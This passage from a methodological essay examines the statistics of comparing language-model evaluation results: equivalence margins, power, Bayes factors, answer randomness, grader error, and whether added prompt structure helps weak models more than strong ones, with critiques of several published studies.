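Researchers often set the margin in raw points. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used a five-point margin to compare eight models near the top of its scale, because models in the next tier were 30–48 points behind. That margin is sensible for deciding whether models belong to the same tier, but on an accuracy scale, a model at 96% could eliminate every error and remain within five points of its starting score. Ku's two-point margin had the same limitation for GPT-5.

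For added structure, it makes more sense to set the margin as a share of the errors that the structure could fix. A team might decide that removing a quarter of them would justify adding the structure. If the answer key is sound, the margin is then 10 points at a baseline of 60% and 1.25 points at 95%. Both margins remove the same share of errors, which is usually what matters when people rely on a model and each error does harm.

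Halving the margin quadruples the number of questions needed. If 2.45% of answers change, as at the 95% baseline in the table, and the true gain is zero, the team needs about 230 questions for 80% power with a three-point margin and about 1,340 with a 1.25-point margin.

Singh compares two methods of compressing the same model. Their scores on 1,000 GSM8K questions were 0.58 points apart, but on 17.7% of the questions one method was right and the other wrong. Singh estimates that showing the methods are equivalent to within two points would take 2,730 questions. This estimate seems too low, because the formula gives each one-sided test an 80% chance of success and both must succeed. If the true difference is zero, both succeed only 60% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 3,780 questions.

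Some researchers report the smallest margin their data support instead of choosing one in advance, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does. For the 200-question example, that margin is 2.3 points. This is useful, but *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls such figures exclusion bounds rather than proof of equivalence, since any dataset supports a wide enough margin.

### Why observed power adds nothing

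Hoenig and Heisey show that power calculated from the observed effect depends entirely on the p-value, so a non-significant result always comes with low observed power in tests like the one in the 200-question example. There, the calculation assumes that the true gain is exactly the observed 0.5 points and gives a power of about 7%. This figure only restates the p-value, so it isn't further evidence that the experiment was too small.

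Suppose another team runs 20,000 questions, and the structure fixes 255 answers and spoils 245, a gain of 0.05 points. The test statistic is the same as in the first experiment, so the p-value and the observed power of 7% are too. But the 90% interval is narrower, from −0.13 to +0.23 points. The first experiment leaves the structure's value uncertain, while the second nearly rules out any gain worth having. Schmidt (2025) makes the same comparison in *Addressing common inferential mistakes when failing to reject the null-hypothesis*, using two medical results that share a p-value of 0.71.

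A related mistake is to treat the smallest effect that the completed experiment could have detected as an upper limit on the true effect. For 80% power, this smallest effect is usually calculated as 2.8 standard errors. In one comparison in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, it was 0.144 standard deviations, but the 95% interval extended to −0.190, so the data were still compatible with an effect larger in magnitude than the "detectable" one. Power calculations remain useful for planning experiments, as long as they assume an effect that would matter rather than the one the team observed.

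### Bayes factors

A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data. Multiplying the odds of the hypotheses before seeing the data by the Bayes factor gives their odds afterwards. Unlike a p-value, a Bayes factor can provide evidence that an effect is absent. *Bayes factors for superiority, non-inferiority, and equivalence designs* (van Ravenzwaaij, Monden and colleagues, 2019) applies the method to clinical trials, including trials meant to show that two treatments are equivalent.

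In the 200-question example, the hypothesis of no effect is that each changed answer is equally likely to be a fix or a spoiled answer. If the alternative hypothesis is that every share of fixes from 0% to 100% is equally likely beforehand, the Bayes factor is 1.9 in favour of no effect, which is weak evidence. For the 20,000-question experiment, it is about 16, so the Bayes factor distinguishes two results that observed power could not.

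The answer depends on the alternative hypothesis. At a 95% baseline, if a structure had a rescue rate of 30% and a harm rate of 1%, 61% of the changed answers would be fixes. Three fixes out of five favour that hypothesis over an even split between fixes and harms by a factor of 1.1. A team should therefore state its alternative in advance, just as it would a margin.

### Random variation in a model's answers

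The calculations so far treat the choice of questions as the main source of random variation. Language models add another source because they usually generate words partly at random, so a model may answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next.

Suppose a model always answers 360 of 400 questions correctly and has a 50% chance of getting each of the other 40 right. Its average score is 95%. If the team runs the identical prompt twice, the model makes about 20 errors in the first run. In the second run, it gets about ten of those questions right and about ten of the 380 it had answered correctly wrong. The apparent rescue rate is 50% and the apparent harm rate is 2.6%, although the team added no structure.

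Rates measured from single runs are hard to interpret without a comparison between two baseline runs. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) makes a similar comparison between two samples from the same model to see what effect its method measures when the true effect is zero.

Asking each question several times and averaging the scores reduces this noise. In the example above, ten answers per question in each condition lower the standard error of the difference from 1.1 to 0.35 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a more typical case, where the gap between the two models' chances of success also varies from question to question. On a test of 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest gain detectable with 80% power from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Further repetition helps less and less because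 it can't remove the variation between questions.

Pairing and averaging may help more when the two conditions are similar. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that, across many pairs of models, randomness in the answers usually added more noise than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a difference between separate samples must be about 11 points to be significant at 50% accuracy. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and pairing with averaging lowers it to 2–4. A comparison of one model with and without a template should benefit at least as much, unless the template changes which questions the model can answer.

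Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words, is not a good substitute. The model might then always answer correctly a question it had been getting right 60% of the time, and always miss one it had been getting right 40% of the time. Miller shows that this can move the randomness from the answers to the choice of questions, where averaging repeated answers can't reduce it. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang found that most of the noise came from the questions at a low temperature and from the answers at a high one, but the total was about the same.

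Repeated runs also don't replace a question-by-question analysis. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) tested equivalence using the overall scores of three runs, and notes that McNemar's test on its 5,000 individual problems would have been stronger and needed no more model calls. Differences in overall score across runs on the same questions reflect only the randomness of the answers, not how the result would vary with other questions of the same kind.

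### Clustered questions and small benchmarks

Standard formulas assume that the questions are independent. Many tests include several questions about one passage, or one problem translated into several languages, so their questions are not independent. If a template helps a model understand a passage with five questions, it may fix all five answers at once, and the team has in effect observed only one success.

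Miller measured how much grouped questions increase the standard error of scores for Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test in which 9,622 questions share 588 passages, the standard error that accounted for the grouping was 3.05 times the ordinary one, so the test was about as informative as one with 1,000 independent questions. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which translates 250 mathematics problems into ten languages, and only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. These figures apply to single scores, so a team comparing two conditions should apply the same correction to the differences between them.

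Miller's formulas can also be unreliable on small benchmarks because they rely on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent observations follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers should not rely on the theorem for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. Standard paired intervals were also too narrow on small tests, while a Bayesian method that modelled the pairing remained accurate.

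Near a ceiling, the warning also applies to larger tests, because the number of changed answers matters more than the number of questions. In the running example, a 1,000-question test at a 95% baseline would produce only about 25 changed answers. If no answers change, the standard error is zero and the ordinary interval has no width, which suggests certainty. Yet even if no answers change on a 200-question test, the structure could still affect up to 1.5% of similar questions.

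### Errors from scoring

The grading procedure can add more uncertainty than any of this. Singh scored the same GSM8K outputs from one model using two rules for extracting the final answer, and got 23.2% accuracy with one and 56.6% with the other. A template that changes how a model presents its answer could therefore appear to help or hurt without affecting the model's reasoning.

When another AI model does the grading, results also depend on the choice of grader and the wording of its instructions. Messing (2026) found in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that, in two applications, standard errors that ignored this variation were 53–70% smaller than the corrected ones. Adding questions makes the problem worse, because the confidence interval narrows around a score that is specific to one grader. A team can instead repeat the grading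 with several models and prompts and include the variation between them in its standard error.

### How often evaluations report uncertainty

Few published evaluations give readers enough information to interpret a null result. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced or used benchmarks and found that few used statistical tests. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey that summarises this review, reports that only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The articles date from 2018 to 2024, and the review may have missed benchmarks that companies released without peer review, so current practice could differ.

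Equivalence tests with a stated margin are probably rarer still. Singh audited 16 claims, from research papers, model descriptions and software documentation, that a compressed model was equivalent to its original. None stated a numerical margin in advance, and none released the answers to individual questions for the tasks supporting the claim. The sample is small and concerns compression rather than added structure, but the missing information is the same. If researchers published whether each answer was right in each condition, along with any grouping of the questions, readers could run the paired test and apply their own margin.

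## Comparing a strong model's gain with a weak model's

The claim that structure helps only weak models often rests on a significant gain for a weak model and a null result for a strong one. This evidence is not enough, because the two gains may be much closer than the labels "significant" and "null" suggest. In *The difference between "significant" and "not significant" is not itself statistically significant*, Gelman and Stern (2006) point out that a change in statistical significance is often not itself significant.

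In a 2005 blog post with almost the same title, Gelman compares an estimated effect of 25 with one of 10, each with a standard error of 10. The larger effect is significant (p = 0.012), and the smaller one is clearly not. But the difference between them is 15, with a standard error of √(10² + 10²) = 14.1, so it is only 1.1 standard errors from zero. Gelman (2019) gives a more extreme case in *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052*. Most researchers would ignore a p-value of 0.2 and treat one of 0.005 as strong evidence, yet the estimates from two identical experiments with these p-values also differ by only about 1.1 standard errors.

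### Testing the difference

The quantity to test is the interaction, here the weak model's gain minus the strong model's:

z = (weak gain − strong gain) / √(SE_weak² + SE_strong²)

In the opening example, the gains were 10 and 0.5 points, with standard errors of 3.4 and 1.3. The difference is 9.5 points with a standard error of 3.6, so z is 2.6 and the 95% interval runs from 2.4 to 16.6 points. The interval excludes zero, so the gains differ. The formula treats the two models' results as independent. If both models answered the same questions, the team can compare their changes question by question, which accounts for any tendency of both models' results to change on the same questions.

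Detecting an interaction usually takes far more data than detecting an average effect. Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, considers an experiment that treats half of each of two equal groups. The estimated interaction, which is the difference between the two groups' treatment effects, has twice the standard error of the estimated average effect. If the effects are 25 and 15, the average is 20 and the interaction is 10. The interaction is half as large and its standard error is twice as large, so detecting it takes 4² = 16 times the sample. With effects of 30 and 10, it takes four times the sample, and with effects of 40 and 0, it takes the same sample.

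An experiment with 80% power to detect the average effect has only 10% power to detect an interaction half that size. When such an interaction reaches significance, the estimate is on average more than three times too large.

The same reasoning applies to comparing two models' gains. If the strong model's gain is half the weak model's and the two estimates are equally noisy, detecting the difference takes eight times as many questions as detecting the weak model's gain. If the strong model gains nothing, detecting the difference takes twice as many.

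Near a ceiling, however, the strong model's gain is small and precisely measured, so an interaction measured in percentage points is easy to detect. The structure from the earlier examples, which fixes 30% of errors and spoils 1% of right answers, adds 11.4 points at a baseline of 60% and 0.55 points at 95%. About 90 questions would detect that difference with 80% power, compared with 74 for the weak model's gain alone. The team would then find a significant interaction even though the structure fixes errors and spoils right answers at the same rates for both models.

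Testing whether the structure fixes a smaller share of the strong model's errors is much harder. If it fixes 30% of the weak model's errors and only 15% of the strong model's, a test with 80% power requires roughly 1,070 questions, because a model with 95% accuracy makes only five errors per 100 questions.

### How the answer depends on the scale

Suppose a template raises a weak model's accuracy from 60% to 70% and a strong model's from 95% to 97%. Which model gains more depends on the measure.

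| Measure of the gain | Weak model, 60% to 70% | Strong model, 95% to 97% | Larger for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 10 | 2 | Weak model |
| Share of errors removed | 25% | 40% | Strong model |
| Odds ratio | 1.56 | 1.70 | Strong model |
| Shift on a bell curve (probit) | 0.27 | 0.24 | Weak model |

The odds are the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones. They rise from 1.5 to 2.33 for the weak model and from 19 to 32.3 for the strong one, and each model's odds ratio is its later odds divided by its earlier odds. The probit scale converts each accuracy into the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area below it. Both scales stretch the region near 100%, but by different amounts, which is enough to reverse the ranking of the two gains here.

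Published comparisons can have the same ambiguity. Ariel and colleagues list one by Chung and colleagues (2024), who studied additional training on tasks phrased as instructions. A model with 8 billion parameters gained more points than one with 540 billion, but the larger model's error rate fell by a larger proportion.

The scale also affects whether the difference between the two models' gains is significant. In the opening example, the weak model gains more on all four measures, but the difference is significant only in points, where it is 2.6 standard errors. It is 0.8 standard errors in the logarithm of the odds ratio and 0.4 in the logarithm of the share of errors remaining.

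Points are the natural scale when every correct answer is worth the same. Over 10,000 questions, the template in the table prevents 1,000 errors by the weak model and 200 by the strong one. If it costs the same to run on both, it prevents more errors per dollar on the weak model. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, accept comparisons of this kind, but they object to concluding from the observed scores that some underlying process also differs.

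On a 100-kilometre car journey, driving at 50 km/h instead of 40 saves 30 minutes, but driving at 70 instead of 60 saves only about 14. The benefit of a gain in accuracy also depends on the starting point. The template in the table raises the average number of questions per error from 2.5 to 3.3 for the weak model and from 20 to 33 for the strong one. For someone who needs long runs of correct answers, the strong model's two-point gain is more valuable.

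The share of errors removed accounts for a strong model having fewer errors to fix. *Rethinking Video Agents* (2026) calculates recovery as a share of baseline errors for this reason, and reports the share of right answers lost separately. A single net figure would hide the losses. A structure that fixes 30% of errors and spoils 1% of right answers removes a net 28.5% of errors at a baseline accuracy of 60%, but only 11% at 95%. The measure also depends on the answer key. If label errors cap accuracy at 98%, a rise from 95% to 97% closes two-thirds of the available gap instead of 40%.

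Dividing a gain by the available errors does not make every comparison fair, because some errors are easier to fix than others. In *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models*, Hou, Mudunuri and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write hints about images and added them to a larger model's prompt. On RealWorldQA, where Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.2 started at about 77%, the hints added 5.1 and 6.2 points, or 22% and 27% of the models' errors. On A-OKVQA, where the baselines of the models given hints were between 84% and 92%, the same two models gained 0.17 and 0.87 points. Those gains are at most about 2% and 11% of their errors, so having fewer errors to fix explains only part of the drop in gains.

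Odds ratios have no upper limit and treat right and wrong answers symmetrically. They also fit a simple model in which all questions are equally hard and an improvement in ability multiplies the odds of a right answer by a constant. Real tests mix easy and hard questions, so the overall odds may not follow that rule. Wagenmakers and colleagues note that two effects can be equal on the log-odds scale but differ on another plausible scale, and that there is no reason to treat the log-odds result as the true one.

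### Interactions that survive any scale

Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, worked out which conclusions do not depend on this choice. In the memory experiments he considered, researchers measure how often people recall something but want to know how much information those people have stored. Better storage presumably leads to more recall, but nobody knows the exact relationship. Any increasing function keeps scores in the same order but can change the distances between them. An interaction therefore holds under every such function only if it involves a change of order, which Loftus calls a crossover.

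A crossover between two models occurs when the structure helps one and hurts the other, or when it reverses which one scores higher. The logic solver tested by Wang, Seggoju and Paschke did both on ProofWriter. It raised the lowest score among the four strong models by about two points and dropped GPT-5-nano from slightly above all four to more than 50 points below them. No change of scale can make the solver's effect on GPT-5-nano equal to its effect on that strong model.

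*Buy three but get only two* gives a quick check for comparisons of two models under two conditions. Such a comparison has three effects: the gap between the models, the average gain, and the interaction. The smallest is always uninterpretable. In the table's example, the gap is 31 points, the average gain is 6, and the interaction is 4 (half the difference between the gains, which makes it comparable with the other two). The interaction is the smallest, so a suitable change of scale could remove it.

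In studies of added structure, the weak model often gains while the strong model's score does not change. Loftus counts this as a crossover if the strong model's gain is exactly zero. Wagenmakers and colleagues call it "borderline nonremovable" because a non-significant result, especially near a ceiling, does not show that the gain is zero. Of the 66 significant interactions they examined in the 2008 volume of *Psychology and Aging*, only four were clear crossovers and 42 were borderline.

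Loftus also considers the case of diminishing returns, where each further improvement in the underlying ability adds less to the score. If the strong model gains at least as many points as the weak one, its underlying ability must have improved more. But if it gains fewer points, its ability could have improved less, equally or more. A smaller gain near the top of a test is therefore harder to interpret than an equal or larger one, and claims about strong models usually rest on this pattern.

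Wagenmakers and colleagues suggest repeating the analysis on several plausible scales, or matching the groups on starting score. The RealWorldQA results happen to include a matched comparison. Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Flash both started at about 77%, and the hints added 1.1 points for Claude and 5.1 for Gemini. The difference in gains is about 2.0 standard errors, just enough for significance. Because the starting scores are almost identical, neither headroom nor the choice of scale can explain it. The published rates imply that, out of 628 questions, the hints fixed 49 errors for each model but turned 42 of Claude's right answers wrong and only 17 of Gemini's, so the difference comes almost entirely from the right answers lost.

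### Plotting gain against baseline

When researchers compare more than two models, they often plot each model's gain against its baseline score. This plot can slope downwards even when every model benefits equally, because the baseline score appears on both axes. They often interpret a downward slope as evidence that structure helps weaker models more. The proposed rule that teams of agents stop helping once a single agent scores about 45% is a claim of this kind.

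If a model has a lucky baseline run, its point moves to the right because the baseline is higher, and down because the gain is the score with structure minus that baseline. An unlucky run moves the point to the left and up. Suppose every model has the same true gain. Let V be the variance of the models' true baseline accuracies and E the variance of the random error in a single score. The expected slope is then

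slope = −E / (V + E)

Suppose the true accuracies have a standard deviation of two points, and random variation in the answers adds an error to each score with a standard deviation of one point. The slope is −1/(4 + 1) = −0.2, so a model that scores five points higher at baseline appears to gain one point less. The team would get the same slope by running the baseline prompt twice and treating the second run as the structured condition. If the true accuracies had a standard deviation of 15 points, the slope would be only −0.004, so the artefact matters most when a study compares models of similar ability.

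The same thing happens with individual questions. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) finds that, within the Llama and Qwen model families, accuracy rose on most questions where the baseline was low and fell on most where it was high. The paper attributes this pattern to regression towards the middle, but notes that regression does not explain why Llama got worse at physics and better at law while Qwen did the opposite.

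A simple remedy is to run the baseline twice, using one run for the horizontal axis and the other to calculate the gain, so that luck in one run doesn't affect the other. Ariel and colleagues did this with different prompt templates. On GSM8K, the gain from step-by-step prompting fell by 0.32 points for each extra point of baseline accuracy when the baseline was a simple request for a direct answer. It rose by 0.34 points with a stricter baseline that cut replies short. On MATH-500, the corresponding slopes were 0.03 and 1.07. Separating the measurements removed the artefact, but the sign of the relationship could still depend on the choice of baseline.

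Another remedy, which the statistician P. D. Oldham proposed in 1962, is to plot each model's gain against the average of its scores before and after the structure is added. This needs no extra run. The covariance between these two quantities is half the difference between the variance of the scores after and the variance before. If every model gains the same amount and the error is the same size in both conditions, the variances are equal and the expected slope is zero. A downward slope then means that the structure brought the models' scores closer together.

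Neither Oldham's method nor a separate baseline run removes a ceiling. A maximum score also brings scores closer together, because models near the top cannot rise much, so both methods would still show a downward slope. In *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, Rohrer and Arslan list scales with floors and ceilings among the situations where an interaction can appear or disappear depending on how researchers scale the outcome.

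### The structured intent experiment

In *Structured Intent as a Protocol-Like Communication Layer*, Peng (2026) interprets such a pattern as a real difference between models. The experiment compared a one-sentence request with a longer, AI-written prompt that specified eight aspects of the task, including its purpose, audience, method and tone. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro each carried out 60 writing tasks in Chinese, English and Japanese. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, scored each output from 1 to 5 in whole numbers for how well it met the user's likely goal.

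Each model therefore produced 180 outputs per condition and could earn at most 900 marks. The last three columns of the table, calculated from the published averages, show how many marks each model lost and what share of them the structured prompt recovered.

| Model | Short prompt | Structured prompt | Gain | Marks lost before | Marks lost after | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 4.778 | 4.994 | 0.217 | 40 | 1 | 97.5% |
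| GPT-4o | 4.656 | 4.833 | 0.178 | 62 | 30 | 52% |
| Gemini | 3.956 | 4.961 | 1.006 | 188 | 7 | 96% |

Gemini's gain was 4.6 times Claude's, which Peng calls a "weak-model compensation effect". On this view, Claude can infer the user's unstated intentions from a short request, so most of the extra information in a structured prompt is redundant, while Gemini infers less and benefits from having the rest supplied. The difference between the two gains was itself statistically significant (p < 0.001), so the claim that they differ does not rest on one gain being significant and the other not. The gap between the two baselines is also far too large for random error to explain.

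But the test compared gains in raw marks, and Claude had only 0.222 points of headroom, so it could not have gained more than that however much the structure helped. Measured as a share of headroom, the effects on Claude and Gemini are almost the same.

Peng acknowledges that a ceiling could also explain the result and that the experiment cannot fully separate the two explanations, but gives two reasons for preferring compensation. One is that Gemini with the structured prompt almost matched Claude, which suggests that the structure closed a real gap in capability. The judge did rate Gemini's outputs much higher with the structured prompt. However, a ceiling would also make the final scores nearly equal, because the judge could not give either model more than a 5. Claude's outputs may still have been better in ways the scale could not measure.

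Peng's other reason is that the pattern appeared in all three languages, which Peng considers unlikely for an artefact of the scale. But the scale was the same in every language, so a ceiling would also produce a consistent pattern. The results were also less uniform across languages than Peng suggests. In English, Gemini and GPT-4o started at 4.450 and 4.400 and gained 0.517 and 0.533. Claude started at 4.650 and gained 0.350, which took it to exactly 5. Gemini's large average gain comes from Chinese and Japanese, where it started at about 3.7. In Japanese, Claude started at 4.983 and could gain almost nothing.

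GPT-4o doesn't fit either explanation neatly. It started below Claude and had more headroom, but still gained less because its Japanese score fell from 4.950 to 4.600. Gemini's Japanese score rose from 3.700 to 4.917. This is a crossover in both senses, since the structured prompt hurt one model, helped the other and reversed their order, so no rescaling of the scores could remove it. Peng suggests that eight sets of instructions were too many for GPT-4o on complex tasks in Japanese. Two shorter prompt formats, CO-STAR and RISEN, left its Japanese score at 4.950, which fits that suggestion. The experiment's most secure difference between models therefore arises partly because the structured prompt harmed the model with the higher baseline.

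The ceiling also weakens a comparison between the three prompt formats. Peng found them equivalent within a margin of 0.2 points, but the eight-part format averaged 4.930 out of 5, so neither alternative could have beaten it by more than 0.07. Peng acknowledges that all three formats may have reached the top of the scale before any difference could show.

There are other reasons for caution. Peng, the study's only author, created the eight-part format and the platform that wrote the prompts. A single AI judge scored every output without an independent description of what the user wanted.

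Peng calls the ceiling the study's primary limitation and recommends a finer scale, such as 1 to 100, or a judge that compares pairs of outputs and picks the better one. A 100-point scale would help only if the judge distinguished between outputs that now all receive a 5. Pairwise comparison avoids that problem. If the judge picked the structured version about as often for Claude as for Gemini, Claude's smaller gain on the 5-point scale would look like a ceiling effect. If it picked Claude's two versions about equally often but clearly favored Gemini's structured one, that would support the compensation explanation.

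## Testing whether the model already does what the structure asks

When a strong model's score stays flat even though the test has room for a gain and enough questions to detect one, the limit is probably in the structure or in what the model does with it. In the opening example, three things could produce this intervention ceiling. The strong model may already list premises and check its results without the template. It may ignore the template. Or it may follow the template in full but be right no more often than before.

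A fourth possibility is that the template replaces a better method the model would have used. The score then falls, or losses on some questions cancel gains on others and the average looks like a ceiling effect.

The remedy depends on why the template didn't help. A team can drop a redundant template for the strong model but may still want it for models that don't reason unprompted. An ignored template may work with different wording, and a harmful one may work without the rule that causes the harm.

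| Mechanism | Check | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| The model already reasons this way | Read its answers without the structure, then stop it from reasoning that way | The steps appear unprompted, and accuracy falls without them |
| The model ignores the added material | Corrupt or remove the material | Neither the answers nor their form changes |
| The model follows the structure without benefit | Measure compliance and count the changed answers | Compliance is high, and few answers change |
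| The structure displaces a better method | Count changes in each direction and read the spoiled answers | Many right answers turn wrong, and the errors trace back to the structure |

The experiments in this section used models released between 2023 and early 2026, so their scores do not describe the current frontier.

### Baselines that already contain the reasoning

Step-by-step prompting, or chain-of-thought, once produced large gains. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) reviewed 1,218 comparisons between chain-of-thought and direct answering, drawn from 110 papers. On average, chain-of-thought added 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, average accuracy was 56.8% with chain-of-thought and 56.1% without it.

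A direct-answer prompt like this may tell the model to answer immediately, so such comparisons measure the value of written reasoning rather than the value of asking for it. Sprague and colleagues noted that ChatGPT and Llama 3.1 wrote out their steps by default on reasoning problems. Asking such a model to write out its steps can be redundant even when the steps are essential, as they were for Qwen4-Max in the experiment by Ariel and colleagues.

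*Capacity, Not Format* separates the two by giving models 100 hard competition problems and asking for answers in JSON, with templates of different lengths. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored 56.3% when it reasoned freely and 58.7% with a template that had one field for reasoning. When the template had only an answer field, the score fell to 17.0%. Someone who compared only the first two conditions might conclude that reasoning made little difference to GPT-4o.

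Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, scored about 90% even with the answer-only template. They may not need written reasoning on these problems, or they may have written it before the JSON. The only way to tell is to read their replies. If a model reasons in a separate phase before replying, reading the reply is not enough, and the team has to switch that phase off or limit it, as Ku did on the LSAT questions.

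### Worked examples that made no difference

Another common structure is a set of worked examples, which are solved problems placed in the prompt before the real question. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested whether these examples still help with mathematics in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*. Their main models were the Qwen2.5 family, released in 2024, and Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Ministral models of similar age. They used the full test sets of GSM8K (1,319 problems) and MATH (5,000 harder problems). Every prompt included an instruction to reason step by step, even when it had no examples, so the comparison isolates what the examples add.

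The examples added almost nothing to the stronger models' accuracy. Cheng and colleagues tried seven ways of choosing eight examples per question, and in most cases the models scored no higher than they did without examples. Where accuracy on GSM8K was higher with examples, the gain was around 0.2 points, or about three problems. Two models from 2023, Llama 2-7B and Qwen-7B, improved substantially with examples, as did the small Llama 3.2-1B.

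The examples might have been too easy for the stronger models. To test this, Cheng and colleagues replaced the solutions in the examples with ones written by more capable models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max. The new examples worked better than the traditional ones and occasionally beat a prompt with no examples, but the improvement was small.

They then corrupted the examples by replacing half of the words with "XXX", shuffling the words, or replacing every word. Accuracy barely changed in most settings. With half of the words replaced, the largest model, Qwen2.5-72B, sometimes did slightly better than with the intact examples.

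Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models tend to ignore the examples, but another of their results shows that the models did read them. Common grading programs took the last number in a reply as the answer, although models without examples often put their answer in a marked box elsewhere. The examples raised scores under this faulty rule because the models copied their answer format, and the gain looked like better reasoning. When the grading programs were corrected to check the box, the prompt without examples scored highest.

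A corruption test also can't show whether a model ignores an example or reads it but learns nothing new, because corrupting the example wouldn't lower accuracy in either case. Cheng and colleagues looked for more direct evidence in the model's attention, the mechanism that weights earlier words as the model writes. The weights on the examples were low, but they came from only one of the model's many attention heads on a single problem. A more informative test would use examples that solve problems by a valid but unusual method. If the model adopted that method and its accuracy stayed the same, it would be using the examples without benefiting from them.

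### Compliance without benefit

To show that a model follows a structure without benefiting from it, a team must first measure whether the model follows it. This is easy with JSON, because a program can check the format. The main template in *Capacity, Not Format* had fields for the model's understanding of the problem, the known values, the approach, each step with a check, and the final answer. On the 100 hard problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6, from early 2026, scored 88.7% with this template and 89.3% when it reasoned freely. It scored 89.3% with an equivalent template in XML, another machine-readable format, and 89.0% with the same instructions in ordinary prose. The grading program found an answer in every usable reply.

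Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from late 2025, started from almost the same score, 88.7%, but fell to 52.5% with the JSON template. Most of the drop came from a length limit that cut off its replies. Haiku wrote much longer solutions than Sonnet, and with the template it hit the limit on 49% of the problems. When the limit was four times as high, its score recovered to 84.0%. A team that looked only at accuracy might have concluded that JSON damaged Haiku's reasoning.

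Sonnet's null result is not secure. In another batch of the same experiment, it scored 93% with the full JSON template, but only 60% and 63% in two later reruns. Its scores in the other conditions stayed stable. The paper attributes the drop to a change in how Anthropic served the model. Even if that is right, the template was harmless only under the conditions of the earlier runs. Reports of null results from commercial models should therefore include the test date and preferably a repeat of the test.

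Filling in the fields also doesn't prove that the fields guided the reasoning. A model may find the answer in its usual way and then write up the steps to fit the template. The team could compare the working in both conditions to check whether the template changed the method or only the presentation.

Weaker models fail the compliance check more often. In *StyleBench*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2025) instructed 15 open models, with between 270 million and 120 billion parameters, to reason in five styles. The smaller models often failed to follow even simple instructions, such as putting the final answer in a box.

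For models with more than 15 billion parameters, the choice of style made little difference on commonsense questions, which depend mainly on what a model knows. But styles that explore several possible solutions did help, mainly in these larger models, on competition mathematics and on the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24. A weak model may be unable to use a structure, so the gain from added structure does not always shrink as models improve.

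### Rules that displace a better method

*You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (Khan, 2025) describes a prompt that seems to have helped an earlier generation of models but hindered a later one. One condition gave the model only the question, and a second asked it to think step by step. The third, which Khan calls Sculpting, asked for step-by-step working and also told the model to act as a "pure mathematical reasoning engine", use only the numbers and relationships in the problem, and avoid outside common sense.

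| Model | GSM8K problems | Question only | Step by step | Step by step with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | 100 | 86% | 91% | 93% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 100 | 88% | 93% | 97% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 100 | 97% | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 1,317 | 94.00% | 96.36% | 94.00% |

Khan calls the change from GPT-4o to GPT-5 a "Prompting Inversion", but the evidence for the loss on GPT-5 is stronger than the evidence for the gain on GPT-4o. On GPT-4o, the rules fixed four answers that ordinary step-by-step prompting got wrong. The net gain was also four, so the rules spoiled no correct answers, and the mid-p value is 0.0625, just short of significance. On GPT-5's full set, the rules produced 79 errors and the ordinary prompt 48. Even if the two prompts failed on entirely different problems, the worst case for McNemar's test, the difference is 2.75 standard errors, which is significant.

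However, GPT-5 gave 1,238 right answers both with the rules and with the question alone. The rules may have changed no answers, or they may have fixed up to 79 and spoiled the same number. A team that compared only these two conditions could easily have called the result a ceiling. The step-by-step condition shows that GPT-5 could score higher and that the rules removed the gain.

The transcripts suggest how the rules helped GPT-4o and hurt GPT-5. In one problem, Christina needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of the guests won't come, and she has invited 16 people. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4o allowed for the absent guests twice and calculated nine bags instead of twelve. The rule against outside assumptions prevented this error. But the same rule interfered with how GPT-5 read ordinary language. In one problem, Ben's phone is "two times older" than Suzy's, which is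 one year old. The answer key takes this to mean two years. Under the rules, GPT-5 read it as one year plus two more and got the final answer wrong. In another problem, GPT-5 refused to apply a second discount because the problem did not give the sale price as a number, although it had just calculated that price.

Some of this harm may depend on the benchmark. Vendrow and colleagues found that models often answer GSM8K's muddled questions correctly by guessing what the writer meant, and Khan's rules discourage such guesses. The same rules might do less harm on carefully worded problems.

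There are other reasons to treat the transcripts with caution. Two of the GPT-4o cases that Khan discusses ended in the right answer under both prompts, so they can't explain the difference in scores. The grading program looked first for the phrase "Final Answer:", which only the prompt with rules required. That could have favoured this prompt on GPT-4o, though it can't easily explain why the same prompt scored lower than the other on GPT-5. Khan also lists the GPT-5 version as a preview from October 2024, about ten months before OpenAI released GPT-5, so it is unclear exactly which model the experiment used.

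Counting changes in both directions gives more direct evidence of displacement. *Capacity, Not Format* reports these counts for Claude Opus 4.7, a stronger model from the first half of 2026.

| Test | Problems | Right only when reasoning freely | Right only with JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
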